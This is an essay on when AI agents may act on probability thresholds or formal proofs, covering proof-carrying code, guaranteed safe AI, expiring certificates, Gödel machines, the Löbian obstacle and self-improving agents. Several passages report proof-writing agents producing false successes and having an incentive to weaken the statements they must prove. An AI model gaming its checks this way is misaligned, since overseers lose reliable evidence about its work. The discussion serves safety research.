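Legal probabilists hold that a standard of proof is simply a probability threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the threshold from how bad each kind of error is, much as the threshold rule does. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the threshold is 0.5. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* answers the objection that a threshold could convict at 0.94 and acquit at 0.93 by arguing that almost any standard has sharp cutoffs and that probabilism only makes them explicit.

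The best argument that high probability alone can justify an act comes from Enoch and colleagues, even though they introduced sensitivity to explain the puzzle. They ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children. System A convicts only on an epistemically superior kind of evidence. System B also accepts other kinds but convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose B, and they call a preference for A a kind of fetishism, since the superior evidence does not help the innocent people A convicts.

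They still defend the law's suspicion of statistics, but on practical grounds. Suppose 98% of a crowd hasn't paid and the courts convict everyone in it on that figure. John will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. A licensing rule that looks only at the type of action has a similar defect, because it gives an agent no credit for choosing its target carefully.

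Smith's reply in *Against Legal Probabilism* doesn't depend on incentives. If the 99-in-100 figure is enough to convict Joe, it is enough to convict everyone who carried out a television, including the customer who paid. The court would then knowingly convict an innocent person. Any working legal system will convict some innocent people by mistake, but Smith sees a clear moral difference between running that risk and convicting a group in which one member is certainly innocent.

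The same thing can happen with the storage volumes. If the agent treats each deletion separately, the rule permits all 1,000, and the live data will certainly be lost. An expected-value calculation can still favor clearing everything. A cutoff of 0.99 implies that losing the live volume is 99 times as bad as clearing an unused one is good, so if clearing one unused volume is worth one unit, clearing everything is worth 999 − 99 = 900 units. If all the data belongs to the company, it may reasonably accept that trade. But if the live volume belongs to a customer who gains nothing from the cleanup and never agreed to the risk, the objection is serious, because that customer is in the same position as the one person who paid for a television.

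Refusing to rely on statistics can also be unjust. Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, discusses lawsuits over pharmaceutical and industrial negligence where someone in a group clearly caused the harm but there is no evidence of who. If courts insist on individual evidence, the injured person may get nothing. A rule that blocks harmless actions for lack of individual evidence also leaves someone worse off.

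### When more is at stake

Many people who accept that high probability can justify an act think the probability required depends on the consequences of a mistake. Philosophers of science discuss this as a problem of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in 1953. No amount of evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we want stronger evidence that a drug isn't toxic than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

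Rudner argued that scientists who only report a probability, and let others decide what to do, still accept a claim about what the probability is. The same applies to an agent that supplies p and lets the harness compare it with the cutoff, because somebody still has to decide whether p has been checked enough.

Thomson makes a similar point about giving one's word. If you ask whether there is cold chicken in the icebox, I can say that I know there is because I put some there this morning. If I'm wrong, you waste a short walk. My duty to make sure grows with what you could lose if I'm wrong, until I ought to get up and look. I also have to consider what you would lose if the chicken is there and you don't act. In Thomson's view, the stakes affect what I may say but not what I know.

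Defenders of pragmatic encroachment hold that the stakes also affect whether someone knows something. Their standard example is a woman deciding on Friday whether to put off a trip to the bank until Saturday. She seems to know the bank will be open on Saturday if little depends on the trip, but not if finding it closed would ruin her, even though her evidence is the same. *Do Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know?* (2014) traces Fantl and McGrath's version to the principle that someone who knows a proposition is warranted in acting on it. On this principle, if she isn't warranted in waiting until Saturday, she doesn't know the bank will be open then.

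The main objection is that two people could have the same evidence and reason equally well, yet only one would know that the bank will be open, just because the other had a larger bill to pay. On Thomson's view, both may know it, but nobody should assure the person with the larger bill that the bank will be open without checking.

Hawthorne and Stanley accept Fantl and McGrath's principle but see a problem in the theory around it. Suppose two laws each impose a £10 fine for the same act, which is worth £19.50 to you. You are 90% sure that each law is in force and 80% sure that both are. The expected fines are £18, so you should act. Taking either law for granted raises them to £18.89, and you should still act, but taking both for granted raises them to £20, and you shouldn't. The theory therefore allows you to know that each law is in force without knowing that both are. An agent that checks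 its assumptions one at a time can miss how small doubts add up.

Their own theory also has an awkward consequence. It gives whatever a person knows a probability of 1, which seems to commit the person to betting on it at any odds. They reply that knowledge disappears when the stakes rise, but concede that this doesn't help with a bet of three dollars against a tiny fraction of a penny. They also reply that taking such a bet can be right in the particular case and still reveal a dangerous disposition, because the same person would bet in similar cases where they lacked knowledge. The second reply matters more for an agent, since the agent's designer is choosing a disposition that will operate in every case. The threshold rule needs neither reply, because it raises the cutoff as the possible loss grows, without any claim about what the agent knows.

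### What a certificate could add

High probability can justify an act when the estimate is well founded and the people who would bear the loss have accepted the risk. A certificate might still provide evidence about the particular action, a reason others can inspect, and someone answerable for it.

The charge of fetishism is right that evidence about the particular action makes it no safer if the probability stays the same. In practice, however, such evidence usually changes the probability. Suppose one of 1,000 volumes holds live data, and the agent checks each volume with a query that is wrong 1% of the time. When the query reports that a volume is unused, the chance that it is the live one falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 99,000. If the agent deletes every volume that passes, it has a 1% chance of destroying the live data, whereas deleting all 1,000 would certainly destroy them. The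 query would also wrongly block the deletion of about ten unused volumes. If it did miss the live volume, it would probably have a fault that engineers could find and fix. There is therefore still a case for individual evidence, but mainly because it reduces errors.

A certificate can still serve that purpose by giving others a reason they can inspect, but so can a well-documented probability. For example, the company can recount its volumes and correct the 0.999.

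Answerability is different because its value doesn't depend on accuracy. In another of Thomson's examples, Alfred, relying only on the odds, tells Bert he knows that Bert's five tickets in a 100-ticket lottery will lose, and urges him to throw them away. Bert has a right to complain even if the tickets do lose, because Alfred gave his word without the grounds it implied. A person can take on that kind of responsibility by signing either a certificate or a probability cutoff, so answerability is no reason to prefer certificates. It is still a reason to name the person who chose the rule, particularly when a mistake would hurt outsiders, such as the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS and had no say in what its agent was allowed to do.

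## Requiring a proof before acting

A formal proof is the strictest certificate an agent can offer. It shows that an action has a stated property in every case the model of the system allows, so the only remaining risk is δ, the chance that an assumption is false.

### What a proof of safety consists of

A proof of safety depends on three things:

- A model describes the system mathematically, including what each operation does to it.
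- A specification states which outcomes count as safe.
- A checker confirms that every step follows by the rules of logic, and that the steps lead from the model to the specification.

Finding the proof is usually the hard part, but nobody has to trust whoever finds it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for a language model. If the model hallucinates a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. The checker is small enough for engineers to verify, unlike the agent that proposes the action.

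### Proof-carrying code

This division of labor goes back to Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Necula's problem was a computer, the host, that has to run a program from a stranger. Tests would cover only some inputs, and monitoring every instruction would slow the program down. Necula's solution has five steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, which says when each instruction is safe and which rules of logic a proof may use.
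2. The producer writes the program and derives a formula from its instructions. If the formula is true, every run of the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the program and the proof together.
4. The host derives the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the proof establishes that formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the host runs the program without monitoring it for violations of the policy.

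Suppose the policy lets a program read only inside a buffer of n bytes, numbered from 0. The program tests whether n is at least 16 and, if so, reads byte 12. From the program, the host derives the formula "if n ≥ 16, then 12 < n", which has a one-line proof, 12 < 16 ≤ n. If an attacker changes the program to read byte 20 but leaves the old proof attached, the host derives "if n ≥ 16, then 20 < n". This is false when n is 18, so the host rejects the program. The scheme works because the host derives the formula itself, so the producer can't substitute an easier one.

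The host must still trust some part of the system. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker inside the Linux kernel. It notes that the original scheme required trust in the checker and the rules of the safety logic, and that a later variant removed the need to trust either. An earlier attempt to bring the idea to modern Linux ended because the proofs were very large. *Keel* uses proofs only for safe programs that the kernel's automatic analysis fails to recognize as safe. Its checker also rejects any certificate that would exceed its resource budget, since a hostile producer could otherwise send a proof that keeps the kernel busy.

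### Agents that repair data pipelines

In 1998 Necula and Lee applied the scheme to "safe, untrusted agents", programs that travel between computers. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) borrows the phrase for language-model agents that repair data pipelines, the chains of programs that turn a company's raw tables into the tables its staff use.

The owner of the data writes a verifier, a function that examines a branch (a working copy of the data) and returns true or false. The agent reads the logs, edits the code and runs the repaired pipeline on a branch. The platform, Bauplan, merges the branch into the production data only if the verifier returns true. It merges all the tables at once, so nobody reads a new version of one table alongside an old version of another.

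Tagliabue and Greco tested this on a pipeline they had deliberately broken with two incompatible software packages. Success rates varied widely between models, and some models, including GPT-5-mini, failed, but the failures did not damage production. The test was a demonstration rather than a benchmark. It shows that a failed repair can be harmless, but it does not measure how often a bad repair would get past the verifier.

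The verifier is also less formal than Necula's checker, as Tagliabue and Greco acknowledge. It tests one result against the owner's business requirements and doesn't prove anything about other inputs. A test may be better for this job, because it runs on the real tables, while a proof would depend on a model of the pipeline. But a test requires a branch on which the agent can try the action first. A payment or an email has no such branch, so the evidence has to come from reasoning about what the action will do. LEANGUARD, which checks tool calls against formal policies, is closer to Necula's checker in this respect. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025) describes a later version of the pipeline design, in which an engineer reviews the branch after the verifier has passed it.

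### A correct proof and a lost backup

Suppose an agent has to add a currency column to a table of bookings, and the owner demands a proof that the migration script deletes no row of that table. The disk is nearly full, so the script first wipes an old volume that holds the backups, then adds the column and fills it in. The agent proves the property, the checker accepts the proof, and every booking survives, but the script has destroyed the backups.

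The proof is correct, and so is the model of the database. The specification is incomplete, because it doesn't mention backups. Two other failures could also cost the owner data, but they need different remedies:

- **A false proof.** The script contains a command that empties the table, and the agent's argument skips it. The checker should reject this proof, so it does harm only if the checker has a bug or the agent finds a way around it.
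- **A wrong model.** The script removes duplicate customers, and the database automatically deletes a customer's bookings along with the customer. If the model leaves out this behavior, the agent can prove that no booking disappears, and the checker will accept the proof. Running the script on a copy of the database would probably reveal the mistake.

The residual risk is at most the sum of the three risks. Suppose that for one script in a million the checker accepts a false proof, for one in 200 the model is wrong in a way that matters, and for one in 50 the specification omits a harm that the script does. The bound is then 0.0001% + 0.5% + 2%, or 2.5001%. A perfect checker would lower this bound only to 2.5%.

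The owner could add backups to the specification, but the next script may damage something else that nobody listed. It is safer to list what the script may change and forbid everything else. "The script changes the bookings table and nothing else" would have protected the backups even if nobody had thought of them. This kind of specification produces more false blocks, since a script that writes a harmless temporary file also violates it. It also protects only what the model includes. If the model covers the database but not the disks, "nothing else" means "no other table", and the agent can still prove that a script that wipes the volume meets the specification.

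All three failures have occurred in practice. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that its proof-writing agent produced false successes. The system therefore rejects any run that weakens the claim, adds to the trusted assumptions or breaks other modules. These checks stop the known ways of cheating but can't rule out new ones. A second checker helps against bugs in the first, and Anthropic used one for its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

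Errors in formal models are harder to notice. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a widely used data store, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, from the appendix of the original paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program.

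Even a faithful model covers only part of a system. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a compression program that its developers had verified in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. The runs found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs outside the area the proofs covered, including one in the Lean runtime, the software on which the program ran. This result supports the proofs but is also a reason to keep testing. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) combines proof and testing by running an agent's code first through a prover, then through tests with known answers, tests against other implementations, and measurements of whether its timing leaks secrets.

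Specifications can fail even when they look right. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, an AI translator declared x a natural number when formalizing the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. If every volume has an ID, an agent could similarly prove that any volume without one is safe to delete. Such errors are common. When one agent formalized graduate-level mathematical statements, 89.5% of its versions compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals.

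An agent that earns a reward for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. The agent that writes the proof therefore shouldn't have the final say on the specification. The person who would bear the loss, or someone acting for them, should approve it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same structure for AI systems in general. A world model would describe how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification would state which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would produce a certificate that people could audit. The certificate could bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Shields, which compute risk from a model while the agent runs, have a similar structure. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a research program along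 these lines, led by Dalrymple.

The structure has since worked best in software. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind report proofs of security properties for the reference implementation of Signal's messaging protocol. They used a mathematical model of the processor, a specification that an AI agent wrote under human guidance, and Lean's checker to verify the proving agents' output. These proofs concern an ordinary program, whereas the 2024 proposal aimed to guarantee the behavior of AI systems themselves.

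Critics of the proposal doubt that anyone can model the physical world well enough. Engineers design software to follow exact rules, but cities and human bodies weren't designed that way. Even chip designers, who work hard to make circuits behave like ones and zeros, can formally verify only small parts of a design. Defenders reply that a model can be inexact, including every outcome that might happen or giving ranges of probabilities, as long as it doesn't leave out the real outcome. Bengio, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, takes this approach in his cautious rule, which considers many hypotheses at once.

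That reply has the same drawback as the cautious rule in the gambling experiment, because the more outcomes a model allows, the fewer actions anyone can show to be safe. The defenders' case is stronger for actions that affect the world through a narrow, well-documented interface, such as a database command or a bank transfer, than for an email, whose effect depends on how someone reacts to it.

Critics also doubt that anyone can specify harm. The usual reply is that a specification can forbid a few catastrophes, or keep the system within conservative limits, without capturing everything people value. But forbidding a few catastrophes would still have left the owner of the bookings table with a valid proof and no backups. Conservative limits would have helped, because they restrict what the system may change. They suit a migration script, whose proper effects someone can list in advance, but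 not a general assistant whose owner wants it to find solutions nobody has thought of.

Some defenders also expect AI to write the models and specifications. The errors above suggest that people will have to review them for some time to come. The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that readers have to trust. Those lines are about 1/250 the length of the proofs, and other projects can reuse the processor model, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read.

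### The price of proof

For decades, proofs took so much work that it was reasonable not to ask for them. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code. Its developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), this took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or roughly 23 lines for each line of code.

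In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, did the work in a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

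The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They restated the expected outcome of each test as a property that had to hold for every input, and Claude wrote proofs for the checker in Rocq, another proof system. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out what the proofs cover:

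- They apply to 239 entry points, the places where the tests call into the libraries.
- They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
- They hold for any input under 64 MB.
- They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

The proofs don't show that the libraries give correct results. A decompression program that always returned the wrong file could satisfy the property, as long as it exited normally and no assertion in the test caught the error. The seL4 proof established a much stronger property, so the difference between 20 person-years for that one kernel and a few weeks for 123 libraries doesn't measure how much less work proofs now take. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the Signal proofs also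 have a limited scope: they cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library.

Comparisons of similar tasks still suggest a large fall in the human work that proofs require. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq to Lean without help, and proved the translations correct. Theorem estimates that the whole task would have taken people three months of work. Another team spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving a property of a payment system by hand. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the team says it wouldn't be surprised if agents could now do over 95% of that work.

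AI has also made it practical to prove more about compiled programs directly, so that the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which real systems use much more widely than RISC-V.

Writing specifications hasn't become easier as quickly as writing proofs has. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that writing the trusted definitions was harder than writing the proofs. Theorem avoided this problem because a translation has a natural specification, which is that it must mean the same as the original. But an agent deciding whether to delete a volume has no original to compare with.

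For agents, it therefore makes sense to prove a property of a tool once instead of writing a new specification for every action. Engineers could prove, for example, that a deletion tool always looks up which services use a volume and refuses to delete it if any do. The proof would then cover each deletion, provided the lookup returned the right answer.

### When a certificate expires

A theorem stays true, but the facts it relies on can change. Suppose an agent proves at noon that no service uses a volume. At 12:05 a colleague attaches one, and at 12:10 the agent deletes the volume. The proof was correct about the system at noon, but the volume was in use when the agent deleted it.

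Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, presents an authorization framework in which evidence counts at a given time only if it is valid and applies to the current state of the system. Suppose a company has tested a trading agent in calm markets. If prices start to swing wildly, the test results are still valid but no longer apply, even though the agent hasn't changed. The framework can then reduce what the agent may do, for example by requiring a person to approve each trade. Test results can also stop applying when the agent's model, memory or tools change.

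The framework keeps a counter, the authority epoch, which goes up whenever the agent's authority changes. Each approval records the epoch in which the agent received it. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and the epoch becomes 42. The enforcement point, which stands between the agent and the market, rejects the order, and the agent must request approval again under the new limit.

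The colleague who attached a service to the volume didn't change the agent's general authority, so the epoch might stay the same. For such cases, the framework has an optional second version number that covers the conditions behind a particular action. Even then, something could change between the last check and the deletion unless the storage system performs both as a single step. The framework also needs a record of what each certificate depends on. Without a record that the proof relies on the list of attached services, a change to that list won't trigger a new check. Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software rejects outdated orders, but they don't show that it would prevent harm in other settings.

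*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) applies a similar rule to business agents. If required evidence expires and nothing equivalent replaces it, an action that the system would otherwise have allowed goes to a person for review. A certificate is also "not a bearer token", so having one doesn't by itself entitle an agent to act.

The age of a proof can matter more than its rigor. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance in any hour that someone attaches a service to the volume. A flawless proof that no service is attached then has about a 1% chance of being out of date after ten hours, but less than a 0.002% chance after one minute. A fresh query that is wrong once in 1,000 times would be about ten times safer than the ten-hour-old proof.

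## Requiring a proof before self-modification

The proofs in the previous section were about scripts, tools and libraries, and the checker stayed the same. An agent that can edit its own code can also change how it searches for and checks evidence, and how much evidence it requires. A bad change to the licensing rule can do more damage than a bad deletion, which destroys one volume, because it can affect every later deletion.

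### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program has a part that deals with the outside world and a part that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, the environment as far as the designer knows it, and a utility function, which scores outcomes and counts the cost of computing time. The search produces candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof. The machine carries out a rewrite when it has proved this inequality for a stated time t:

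utility of switching to the new program at t > utility of continuing with the old program at t

Continuing with the old program includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side covers every better rewrite the search might still find. A rewrite that improves on the current program can therefore fail the test if waiting would lead to something better still. Schmidhuber calls the machine's changes globally optimal because each has a higher utility than waiting for an alternative. The theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still prove false statements, so the conclusion requires true axioms.

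The proof only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent whose fridge is empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The agent doesn't need to work out the best route to prove that it should leave now. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better by the standards of the old one.

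Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some useful rewrites have no proof, and a machine with limited time also has to pass over those whose proofs it can't find. For learning systems, the main difficulty is the lack of a sufficiently accurate model of the system on which to base a proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers giving a coding agent more tools, such as one that runs tests. Whether this helps depends on how the underlying model was trained and on the task, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to prove how a language model will respond to a new tool. Uncertainty alone doesn't rule out a proof, because a proof can be about probabilities, as *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out.

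### Why an agent can't vouch for its own proofs

Another difficulty would remain even with a perfect model. Let T be a formal theory, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Version 1 of an agent deletes a volume, or installs a successor, only if T proves that doing so is safe. Version 2 is faster and follows the same rule. Version 1 has to decide whether to install it:

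1. Version 1 reads the code of version 2 and proves in T that if version 2 deletes a volume, then T proves the deletion safe.
2. To approve version 2, it needs a stronger conclusion, that if version 2 deletes a volume, then the deletion is safe.
3. The missing step is "if T proves that a deletion is safe, then it is safe", for every deletion that version 2 might carry out.

Anyone who relies on T already believes the missing step, but by Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T already proves φ. Version 1 can therefore supply the missing step only for deletions that it can already prove safe. It would have to settle in advance everything version 2 might do, leaving version 2 nothing to decide. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves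 successors very similar to itself, so its design repeats like a tile.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence L that states "if T proves L, then φ". Then:

1. Suppose T proves L. T can verify that proof, so it also proves "T proves L". Combining this with what L states, T proves φ.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
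3. Combined with the assumption, this means that T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
4. That statement is L. So T proves L and, by step 1, T proves φ.

The argument holds for any φ. If T could prove the missing step for every deletion, it would also prove that every deletion is safe, including the deletion of a live database.

The Gödel machine appears to face the same obstacle, because the value of a rewrite depends partly on what the new program will go on to prove and do. One of Schmidhuber's examples of an easy proof is that doubling the speed of part of the proof search is worth the brief time the change takes. Even this proof arguably assumes that acting on the later proofs will be beneficial.

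### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to give version 1 a stronger theory, consisting of T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. Version 1 can then approve a version 2 that uses T. But version 3 would have to use a still weaker theory, so each generation can prove less than the one before and the chain eventually ends.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline. One method adds an unknown number k to the theory. While k is above zero, an agent may treat its successor's proofs as true, and each generation lowers k by one. People outside the system can see that k may be arbitrarily large, but the theory can't prove that k is above zero. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say these methods only partly address the underlying puzzles, and it is hard to say what k would mean to a real agent.

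Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, instead changes what the agent has to prove. In Payor's example, a program answers two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts some other program as its successor. It should take the chocolate, and so should every later successor. The obvious rule is to accept a successor only if T proves that it and all its successors will take the chocolate. A program with this rule can't accept a copy of itself, because of Löb's theorem. Payor therefore defines "good" differently:

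A program is good if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is good.

Now take a program that accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor exactly when T proves that the successor is good. To show that this program is good, T has to show that it accepts only successors that T proves good. That is the program's rule, so the claim reduces to "if T proves the successor good, then T proves the successor good". The program can therefore accept a copy of itself, and it accepts every successor that the obvious rule would have allowed.

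The method still assumes that T proves only true things, but the agent no longer has to prove this. The people who deploy the program need the assumption to conclude that every successor will really take the chocolate. That seems reasonable, since they already needed it to rely on the first program. Payor notes that someone proposed the idea 13 years earlier, and calls the method brittle. For example, it rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists. Accepting that successor would require T to go from "T proves that T proves it" to "T proves it", which is the forbidden step again.

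*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* describes probability as the leading earlier approach. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximize expected utility. One result assumes that the agent chooses its entire policy at once and is rewarded only for its outward behavior. Any policy that involves self-modification then has a counterpart that behaves identically without it and scores the same, so the agent never has a reason to prefer self-modification.

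Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles every later choice, and the agent never has to rely on a decision it can't foresee. A second result lets the agent make each choice separately, but it assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". This is close to the assumption that Löb's theorem prevents a logical agent from proving.

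### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Critics object that people who verify software never run into this problem. Engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs, even though no method can decide such facts for all programs. A designer can choose successors that are easy to analyze and require a proof for each one. People also predict their own behavior well enough without a formal theory of it.

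Defenders reply that the difficulty comes from a particular kind of program, not from general limits on program analysis. A proof about a deletion tool describes what fixed code does, but a self-improving agent will build programs that decide later, using evidence nobody has yet seen, what is safe and what to build next. A proof about such an agent has to show that its future reasoning will be right. They also consider human self-prediction a poor model, because an agent might change itself billions of times, and a small chance of error in each change would add up.

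The critics seem right about present systems. In the examples from the previous section, the checker is separate from the agent and engineers vouch for it, so no program has to certify itself. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, similarly suggests keeping one level of the learning algorithm fixed in more powerful AI. The obstacle becomes serious when an agent may replace the checker. Designers can forbid that, but then the checker can't improve unless people improve it.

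### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues keeps the idea of an agent that rewrites its own code but drops the proof. It starts with one simple coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round:

1. The system picks an agent from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.
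3. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on up to 200 if it ranks near the top.
4. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code.

The last step is a much weaker requirement than Schmidhuber's, because it deliberately lets a new agent join even with a lower score than its parent's. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, included two that did worse than their parents. A rule that required every change to be an improvement would have rejected those two, and the best agent could not have descended from them.

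After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. The agents improved only the code around the underlying language model, for example by adding a more precise editing tool or by making several attempts and choosing the best. The 30-point rise on SWE-bench is too large to be just luck in picking the highest score, since a score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which wasn't used to select it. But tests of this size can't show whether a single change worth one or two points was an improvement.

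The method assumes that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of whole lineages. This is closer to Schmidhuber's comparison, which also judges a change by what it leads to.

Benchmarks may also leave out safety, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated selection could then make agents' behavior worse with each generation. They ran everything in isolated sandboxes with time limits and didn't let the agents change the rules of the search. The weak entry requirement suits an archive of sandboxed experiments, but it would be a poor rule for deciding which version should control a production database.

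### One error budget for every change

The Statistical Gödel Machine (Wu et al., 2025, revised 2026) has a stricter rule and adopts a change only with a statistical certificate that the new version scores higher than the current one. Small risks of error add up over many tests, as they do over many actions, so all the tests share a single error budget, δ.

Let α_k be the maximum probability that the kth test approves a change if it is no improvement, given everything that happened before the test. The theorem says that if the α's add up to no more than δ, then:

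P(the system ever adopts a non-improvement) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

This holds because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The tests don't have to be independent, and the agent can use all earlier results to design its next change, as long as each test remains valid given that history. Fresh random samples are one way to ensure this.

The designer may not know how many changes the agent will propose, so an equal split of the budget won't work. One allocation that does is:

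α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

The first n tests together use δ × [1 − 1/(n + 1)], which is always less than δ, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1). With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. Failed tests count too, and restarting the system must not reset the count.

One of the tests is a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and compares the two versions on randomly chosen tasks, betting a fixed fraction of the stake on the new version each time. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α_k is at most α_k. In the kth test, the system adopts the change when the stake reaches 1/α_k, which is 40 for the first test and 2,200 for the tenth.

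If the scoring rule stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system's true score never falls. This guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's because it doesn't compare a change with what further search might find, and it doesn't promise that the system will improve. The agent can't alter the scoring, the test data or the record of the budget. Keeping the checker fixed in this way avoids the Löbian obstacle.

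### What the certificates cost

Wu and colleagues first tested the rule on a problem small enough that the right answers are known. A program approximates 36 integrals, and each proposed change alters how finely it divides the interval. Its score is the share of integrals it approximates within a set tolerance. They ran each rule 2,000 times, with 40 proposals per run. The light screening in the table adopts a change if it does better in eight comparisons, and the other two rules add a longer test.

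| Rule | Runs with a non-improvement | Average final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Separate 5% limit for each test | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| One 5% budget for all tests | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

Under light screening, every run with an error included a change that lowered the score. The shared budget prevented these errors but used about 8.9 times as many comparisons as light screening. Simple per-test confirmation did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons than the shared budget. With a stricter tolerance, light screening made no errors either, and all three rules reached the same score. The experiment supports careful testing but gives no reason to prefer a shared budget.

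The difference appeared in simulations where many changes had no effect. At least one non-improvement was adopted in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with the shared budget, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with separate tests. But the shared budget also blocked more useful changes, and these false blocks can be a large loss, since nearly all the errors it prevented were harmless changes with no effect. In one setting where the improvements were small, it adopted 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for separate tests.

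False blocks become more common because the standard gets stricter with each attempt. Suppose each comparison scores +1 or −1 and a change improves the average by 0.1. With at most 512 comparisons, the test approves this change 28.7% of the time at a fixed 5% level. Under the shared budget, it approves the change 23.6% of the time on the first attempt, 4.6% on the tenth and 1.0% on the fortieth. No test with at most 512 comparisons could approve it more than 14.6% of the time on the tenth attempt.

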